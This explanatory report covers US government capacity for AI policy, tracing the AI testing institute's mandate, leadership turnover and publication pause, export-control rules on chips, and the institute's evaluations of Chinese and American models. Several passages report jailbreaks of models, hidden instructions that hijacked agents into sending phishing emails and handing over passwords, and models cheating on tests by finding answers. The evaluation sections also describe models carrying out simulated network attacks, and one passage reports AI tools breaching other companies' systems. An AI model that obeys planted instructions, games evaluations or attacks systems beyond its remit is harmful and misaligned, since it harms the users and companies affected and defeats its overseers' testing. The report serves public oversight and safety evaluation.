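# Government capacity for AI policy: the US AI Safety Institute and export-control enforcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security

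## What government capacity means, and the two US offices at issue

Government capacity is a public body's ability to do its job. In AI policy, that job is unusually technical. To act on advanced AI, officials have to find out what a new model can do and who holds the chips that train and run the most powerful models. In the United States, both tasks fall largely to two small offices in the Department of Commerce. An institute founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute tests AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

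### Why a government might want its own experts

In June 2026 security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by getting round the safeguards that stop them from helping with dangerous requests. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back for 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that it remains unclear exactly what the researchers had found and whether any third party checked it.

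Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and a government without its own tests has to rely on what others tell it. Rasser describes this as capture, meaning that an industry steers the officials who are supposed to oversee it, and wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews. Rasser expects the objection that industry would capture the new agency too, or that whoever held power would politicise it, and replies that the present arrangement is already more exposed to both. The June episode is decent evidence of exposure to capture, since officials acted with no routine way to check a company's claim. It is weaker evidence on politicisation, because an agency answering to the same president might have felt the same pressure.

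Rules also need terms that somebody can measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, also depends on a term that must be measured. It invites developers of "covered frontier models" to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.) The order does not define which models are covered. Agencies had 60 days to write a definition, using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, for skill at cyber operations. The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing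 framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the range of models covered among the things outsiders did not know.

That benchmark is classified, which is another reason for the government to have its own experts. Whether a model's hacking skill is alarming depends on what hostile governments can already do and which vulnerabilities remain in military and intelligence networks. Agencies such as the National Security Agency keep much of that knowledge secret, so a company cannot make this judgment alone.

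The government could also let AI developers police themselves. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this approach with car safety, where a federal agency runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. Government testing of AI carries risks too, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems full of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

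### The five parts of capacity

An office can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so the later cases all divide capacity into these five parts.

- Legal authority is what an office may order or forbid. The bureau can refuse permission for a chip sale, while the institute has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.
- Access to information is what an office gets to see, and on whose terms. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute's parent agency their major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but not every frontier developer had signed such an agreement.
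- Skilled people are the staff who can do the work, and the leaders who stay long enough to direct it. The director who joined the institute in April 2026 was out within days.
- Money is what an office has to spend each year. The institute gets $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.
- Independence is an office's freedom to reach and publish findings that its superiors or the industry would dislike. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the institute's officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office.

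The parts can conflict. Critics of that last arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings, but ABC News also gives the opposing view, that staff closer to the president might win more prominence and funding. Authority without information is also a risk. In June the Commerce Department had enough legal power to cut off worldwide access to two models, and nobody has shown publicly that it had checked the evidence.

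### The institute and the testing of models

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

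The latest name follows Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. US agencies have since written "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, although *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some were still writing AI in December. The change is only in wording. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SI has the legal definition AI already had, and that older rules, contracts and grants are exempt. This report uses "AI" except in official titles.

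The institute mainly runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability test, the testers give the model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score the results. To test safeguards, they try to persuade or trick the model into helping with something it should refuse. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it, which is closer to the real worry. None of these methods is as settled as a car crash test. A model's score can depend heavily on the tools, time and instructions that testers give it, and a low score may only mean that they did not try hard enough. Models can also cheat, for instance by finding the answer instead of working it out. The institute's researchers have written about cheating by AI agents, and NIST is taking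 public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until 22 February 2027.

The institute's ability to test a model also depends on how the developer distributes it. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, so anyone, including the institute, can download and run it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way in June 2026, and the institute assessed it without needing an agreement. Most leading American models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents. The institute needs the developer's consent to test one of these models before release or with its safeguards off.

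NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out the institute's duties, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden means of access that a maker could exploit later. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. These duties include no power to license a model, order a change to it or delay its release.

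Executive Order 14409 set up a review scheme that, according to the Congressional Research Service, stops short of licensing or compulsory clearance and would leave a gap if major developers declined to take part. Conner, however, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The institute is not central to the scheme. The order assigns the classified benchmark to the National Security Agency and other security and White House offices, and gives NIST a role only in a separate framework for companies to disclose their models.

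### The bureau and how an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets binding rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It also decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. Most American commercial exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use, according to the bureau's guide for exporters, *Commerce Control List Classification*.

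An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number and a technical description, which for an advanced AI chip is based on measures of computing performance. The exporter then checks that number against the destination on a country chart. Goods that fall under the regulations but are not on the list are mostly low-technology or consumer products, and they can often be exported without a licence.

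Export rules sort destinations into groups, and the most important one for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). China and Russia are both under embargo, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations*. Membership depends on foreign policy rather than on a country's use of chips. For example, the bureau removed Cambodia in February 2026 because the United States had lifted its arms embargo. Rules on chips usually name Macau, a Chinese territory, alongside the group.

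An export may need a licence because of who the buyer is, even if the item and destination country do not require one. The best-known list of such buyers is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security often refuses. The bureau also keeps an Unverified List of parties it could not confirm as the true end users in earlier deals, and exporters must treat a name on it as a warning sign. A listed company can get around these lists by buying through a subsidiary. The bureau wrote a rule extending its controls to the affiliates of certain listed organisations, but suspended it for a year in November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

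If a licence is necessary, the exporter applies and the bureau reviews the application under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau refuses unless the applicant can show good reason to approve, while "case-by-case review" starts with no presumption either way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January. A licence can also carry conditions. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users.

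The United States claims jurisdiction over exported items even after they leave the country, including when they are reexported from one foreign country to another or transferred within a foreign country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, illustrates how the controls work. An American firm that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a Malaysian company for a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that the chips might move on to a buyer or use for which their export was not allowed. The sale does not need that licence if the data centre belongs to an American company that meets certain reporting requirements. But if a data centre's operator later starts to supply a large volume of computing power to a company with a Chinese parent, the operator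 itself must get a licence, even though no chip has moved.

Those who break the rules face fines, and prison if convicted in a criminal case. The bureau can also put offenders on its Denied Persons List, which bars them from dealing in American exports. When foreign buyers are outside the reach of US courts, adding them to the Entity List is often more practical.

Export controls suit chips better than software. Chips are made in highly specialised factories and shipped, so officials can count them and in principle inspect them. A model's weights are a file, and once a developer publishes them, no licence can recall the copies. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In June the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an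 export to that person's country. But according to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the United States when a foreigner prompts a model on American servers. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the bureau's earlier attempt to control models as well as chips, in a January 2025 rule. The bureau never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The advantage of controlling chips rather than models is only relative, since a company in Beijing can rent time on a chip in Malaysia much as it would use a model over the internet.

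### How the money reaches them

Both offices depend on Congress for money each year, and news reports often confuse three different figures: the president's request, the amounts in committee bills, and the enacted amount. The US budget year begins on 1 October and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. Some months before the year starts, the president sends Congress a funding request for each agency, which carries political weight but isn't legally binding. The House and Senate appropriations committees then write their own bills, in which they may propose more for an office than the president asked for, or nothing. The amount is enacted, and the agency can spend it, only once both chambers have passed the same text and the president has signed it or Congress has overridden a veto.

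Congress often misses the October deadline. It then usually passes a stopgap law that funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level, which makes it hard for an office to expand even if the budget request or the committee bills included more money for it. Without a stopgap, much of the government shuts down.

A law that creates an office or makes it permanent may authorize a sum for it, but Congress still has to provide the money through an appropriation. Executive orders don't provide new money either. The Congressional Research Service points out that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations. The order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws within 30 days, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in fiscal year 2027.

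## The US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026: mandate, leadership and independence

Congress has never passed a law establishing the institute. Presidents and commerce secretaries created it, renamed it and redirected its work by executive decision, and other officials could undo each decision the same way. Bills in Congress would establish it in law, but for now its authority and independence depend heavily on who is in charge.

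### Founding and the 2024 agreements

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Trump later revoked. The administration announced the institute within days, at the time of an AI safety summit in Britain, and put it inside NIST. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and its consortium had more than 280 organisations by the end of that year.

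Biden's order did require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The institute itself still depended on developers' consent.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with NIST in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests. This mattered two years later, when officials wanted the institute to stop publishing and no agreement required it to continue. At the time, though, the institute was fairly open. NIST's list of the institute's announcements from the Biden years includes a joint test with its British counterpart and draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks.

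Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the compulsory reporting. The voluntary agreements stayed in place, and the companies later renegotiated them with the new administration.

### A new mission in 2025

Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its title and changing much of its purpose. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Under the new mandate, which NIST still publishes, the institute must test for national security risks and assess how far foreign AI systems are spreading and how the United States compares with its competitors. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

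The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes building human values into a system, to AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The institute's mandate fits that description only loosely, because testing whether a model could help somebody make a weapon is part of both safety and security.

When the institute was renamed for the second time, in autumn 2026, the opening sentence of its mandate stayed the same except for the new terms. An older copy of the sentence on a partner's web page, Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, shows this.

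The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the institute more specific tasks. The institute was to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks, and to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Because the plan is a policy document, it gave the institute no new legal powers or money. The words "as appropriate" left officials free not to publish.

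By March 2026 the institute was presenting itself largely as a promoter and protector of American AI. In a slide presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed its five focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

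An office with those goals has a reason to find flaws in Chinese models and to help American companies fix flaws in theirs, but less reason to announce that an American model is dangerous. None of the goals forbids such an announcement, though an official who wanted to suppress one could cite the institute's stated purpose.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the institute's director, but he held the post for only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him, and attributes this partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His appointment raised a legitimate concern about conflicts of interest, because the director oversees tests of Anthropic's models and those of its rivals. However, excluding people from the leading companies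 would leave out many of those who know most about testing frontier models.

Chris Fall took over the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a Commerce Department spokesperson on the resignation and reports an official's claim that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary.

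Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave a different account in an August letter to Lutnick, citing public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men (Khanna 2026). The evidence that Burns was ousted is good, but it is much weaker for Fall. If Fall was only a stopgap, his departure does not suggest a purge, but it does mean that the administration had gone since April without settling on a permanent director.

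NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of the institute. In July Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that the post was still vacant. An acting head who also runs NIST has limited time for the institute. A temporary leader also finds it harder to refuse a White House request or to promise a company that the terms of an agreement will last.

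### The May agreements and the June order

The institute's formal access to models expanded during this upheaval. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements allow the institute to test models before release and again after deployment, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). They build on the earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Five major American developers had now signed agreements, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

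Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The removal does not mean the agreements ended, but they are voluntary, and without a public description outsiders cannot tell whether their terms have changed.

Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June and included a voluntary scheme for the government to see the most capable models early. The scheme could have bypassed the Commerce Department. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the order with a draft from May. The final text cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

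That addition gave the department only a modest role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, doesn't name the institute. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the scheme. They consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and several White House officials. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", and the order doesn't list NIST among those the director must consult on that decision.

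Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum with a similar aim, directing defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

The order did not cancel the institute's agreements, and Reuters reported in October that the institute has a role in the testing framework. That role remains unclear while the framework is secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration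 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The institute may therefore see more models than it did in 2024 but have less influence over what happens to them. A company that has to satisfy the NSA might also put less effort into the institute's tests, because the institute cannot affect a model's release, although no company has said so publicly.

### When the institute stopped publishing

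The institute was still publishing evaluations on 1 May 2026, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises that story and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from The Standing, a less established outlet, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The instruction is not public, so its exact date and scope are unknown.

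The institute still published some work after June. NIST (2026) released the institute's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July. That month it also released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model. The institute has also kept issuing guidance under its newest name. NIST lists a document on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and the draft on uplift studies.

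The evidence suggests that officials paused reports on model reviews in early June, made exceptions for at least two Chinese models in July, and did not pause general guidance. ABC News is therefore too sweeping when it reports that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". The pause probably affects American models most, because the institute tests them under confidential agreements and the new federal scheme covers them.

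It is also hard to say how much the public lost. The Standing writes that the institute had published more than 40 evaluations before the halt, but ExecutiveGov, reporting on a NIST announcement, says that it had completed more than 40. The second account is more believable, and it implies that the public may never have seen many of the evaluations, even when publication was allowed.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, but it does not cover everything that disappeared. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer systems could show attackers which model to use and what to try. The government may also want to fix its own weaknesses before revealing that a model can find them. Publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, such as that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points, would not help hackers. The Action Plan had specifically asked for such findings,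 but Khanna's letter cites reporting that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models left them out.

### What Congress asked

The first known objection in Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build on the work, and that reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He presented publication as a way to compete with China, which was one of the administration's own goals.

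On 3 August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the White House and three cabinet secretaries with broader questions. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) says the senators wanted the administration to explain its process for assessing frontier models and its policy on limiting access to them. The timing was awkward for the White House because Anthropic and OpenAI had just disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, as Rozen reported that day in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

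Khanna's letter followed on 13 August and dealt with the institute directly. It asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the web page on testing agreements and the block on publishing assessments. Khanna also wanted to know:

- how the Commerce Department would respond to the weak safeguards that the joint British and American study had found in Kimi K3
- how it would measure the risks of Chinese models while the institute had no permanent director
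- whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda

The deadline was 1 September, and no reply from Lutnick has become public. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick in October that the department had "not even formally replied" to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) set a new deadline of 6 November. Her complaint suggests that silence is normal at the department, but it concerns only her own requests and does not prove that Khanna got no answer.

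Khanna and Lofgren also wrote as members of the minority party, who can ask a department for documents but normally cannot force it to produce them. A committee's majority can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence.

### Moving closer to the White House

The White House's involvement in running the institute seems to go back to spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information on 12 October, says Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier. That would be around April, when Burns arrived and left, and well before Fall's resignation left the top job vacant. On this account, a cabinet secretary chose to share control of the institute, rather than the White House seizing it.

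The same story reported a plan to move three senior officials, whom it did not name, from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the institute's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI, citing problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press published its account of informal reporting to a White House office on 8 November. The story does not identify the office, and its two sources asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The October plan and the November account may well describe the same arrangement, in which case the two reports support each other. Both rely on unnamed people, however, and nobody has published a document setting out the new reporting line.

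The informal arrangement is harder to oversee because the institute still officially belongs to NIST. A formal transfer would establish who appoints the director and who approves reports before publication. Under the current arrangement, a White House official might ask for a change to a draft and leave no record that Congress or a court could easily find.

Two other developments this autumn mainly leave the institute out. The first is September's voluntary safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Checking whether companies keep their promises would be a natural job for the institute, as the government's main AI testing office, but ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the pact. Until someone is given that job, the pact does not expand what the institute can see or require.

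The second is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) names its four leaders, who come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but not the Commerce Department. According to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the Force has no legal authority, so it cannot take over the institute's duties by itself. It still adds another layer between the institute's staff and the president.

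The Force was to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who has since left that job. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the person who had kept the many agencies involved in AI policy in line. Influence that depends on access to a few officials can disappear when they leave.

### Whether the tie will weaken or strengthen the institute

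Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest. Critics fear that the White House will silence such experts, and the events of 2026 give that fear some support. The White House had already removed a director and stopped reports while the institute was part of NIST, so being there had offered little protection. Closer ties to the White House would make such interference easier.

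Those who expect the tie to bring the institute influence and money can point to the June licence order against Anthropic's models, though nobody has shown that the institute's testers took part in that decision. If its senior people worked next to the officials who make such decisions, they could at least tell them whether the evidence was sound. Not every company wants a weak tester, either. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News, although a company might prefer one friendly federal office to a stricter regulator.

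Both sides could be right, because the institute could gain influence inside the government while losing the freedom to tell the public what it finds. Judging the arrangement therefore requires separate evidence on the institute's influence and on its freedom to speak publicly.

The most useful sign of the institute's independence would be a public report that embarrasses an American developer or the administration. The reported reason for the June pause was that the government needed time to carry out the executive order, but the White House said in August that the testing framework was final. Each month of silence since then has weakened that explanation and modestly strengthened the critics' case. However, the institute might have found nothing alarming, or it might have good security reasons to keep a finding classified.

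Comparisons with the British institute would help outsiders judge the American institute's independence, especially when the British one publishes a harsher result on the same model or publishes when the American one does not. Differences in test methods could explain some gaps, so a pattern across several models would be stronger evidence than a single case. The drafts of American reports and White House officials' comments on them would be better evidence still. An inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department, could examine those without releasing secret details.

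The institute has influence if its findings change what developers or officials do. Officials could show that a developer fixed a safeguard or delayed a release because of the institute's tests, or that they consulted the institute before their next emergency order. A larger enacted budget and a permanent director with real technical experience would also support the optimistic view. If the three officials move and the institute doesn't replace them, the White House will gain three advisers by shrinking an already small testing office.

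## How the institute tests AI models: the DeepSeek evaluation and others

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested two American models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. UK AISI dates the o1 test to 18 December 2024. Since Lutnick changed the institute's mission in 2025, all the evaluations of individual models that NIST lists have been of Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. The first, a report on DeepSeek, was published on 30 September 2025.

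### What the DeepSeek report found

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and its R1 model made the company popular. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The institute compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

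The institute's DeepSeek evaluation used 19 benchmarks. Many were public tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real software bugs. The institute built others with universities and federal agencies. It wrote its own test of political censorship because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*.

NIST's main finding was that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved. CAISI published these figures in December 2025 with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

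| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
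| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The headline finding holds on all eight of these tests, but only when V3.1 is compared with the best American model on each. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of them. It beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with downloadable weights, on six, losing only on cyber. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers in 2025 was choosing between V3.1 and gpt-oss, and on capability alone it had good reason to pick the Chinese model.

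NIST reported that, across 13 benchmarks, one American model was on average 35% cheaper than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The institute ran the models as agents, able to act for a user through tools such as email, and hid hostile instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords in the simulated environment. When the institute used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

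In the censorship test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The ratios for hijacking and censorship are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because "four times as many" could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. The institute's report on Kimi K2 Thinking did give rates, finding that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The institute had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones.

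### Newer models in 2026

One of the DeepSeek report's main findings, on cost, no longer held when the institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The institute put the model about eight months behind the American frontier but found it cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

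Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with a six-month-old OpenAI model, and level in cyber skills with a four-month-old Anthropic one. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when testers had it build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. But none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, so the institute's finding about DeepSeek's agents does not apply to Chinese models in general.

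The joint British and American study of Kimi K3 followed in July. The testers had the model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. NIST takes this as evidence that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

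On 17 September, well after the reported pause in publication, the institute released an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe that result and their own tests of the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.

### Obtaining the model

For GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models it was compared with, the institute downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It did not use the developers' online services, which might have given different results, especially on safeguards. Running the models itself took powerful hardware (Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips) and engineers who know how to run a very large model without degrading it, because a mistake in the settings can make a good model look bad. To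 rule out such mistakes, the institute first repeated some of the developer's published tests and checked that it got the same scores.

The institute needed less hardware to test American models because it reached them through the companies' cloud services. It needed more cooperation, though, because the capability tests used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that ordinary customers can't get. These versions lacked system-level safeguards, the filters that a company puts around a model to catch dangerous requests. The institute left in place the refusals that the companies had trained into the models, so the scores may still somewhat understate what the models can do.

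The testers had neither arrangement in full for Kimi K3. They published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. NIST says the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. The institute would face the same problem with any Chinese developer that stopped publishing weights, since it has no testing agreement to fall back on.

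### Choosing the tasks

A public benchmark is cheap to use and lets outsiders check the result, but its questions and answers often end up in the text on which companies train their models. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test built by the institute in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Leaked questions may partly explain why the gap is smaller on the public test, though PortBench is also harder.

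DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while the institute put it level with models eight months old. The estimates differed largely because they were based on different tests. The institute said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, to guard against the suspicion that it had picked the tests on which China did worst. That claim would be easier to trust if it published the list before running the tests, because the list changes. The GLM-5.2 report, two months later, dropped an abstract reasoning test from the results table and added ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The change may well be innocent, since V4 Pro had done badly on the reasoning test and dropping it was unlikely to make Chinese models look worse.

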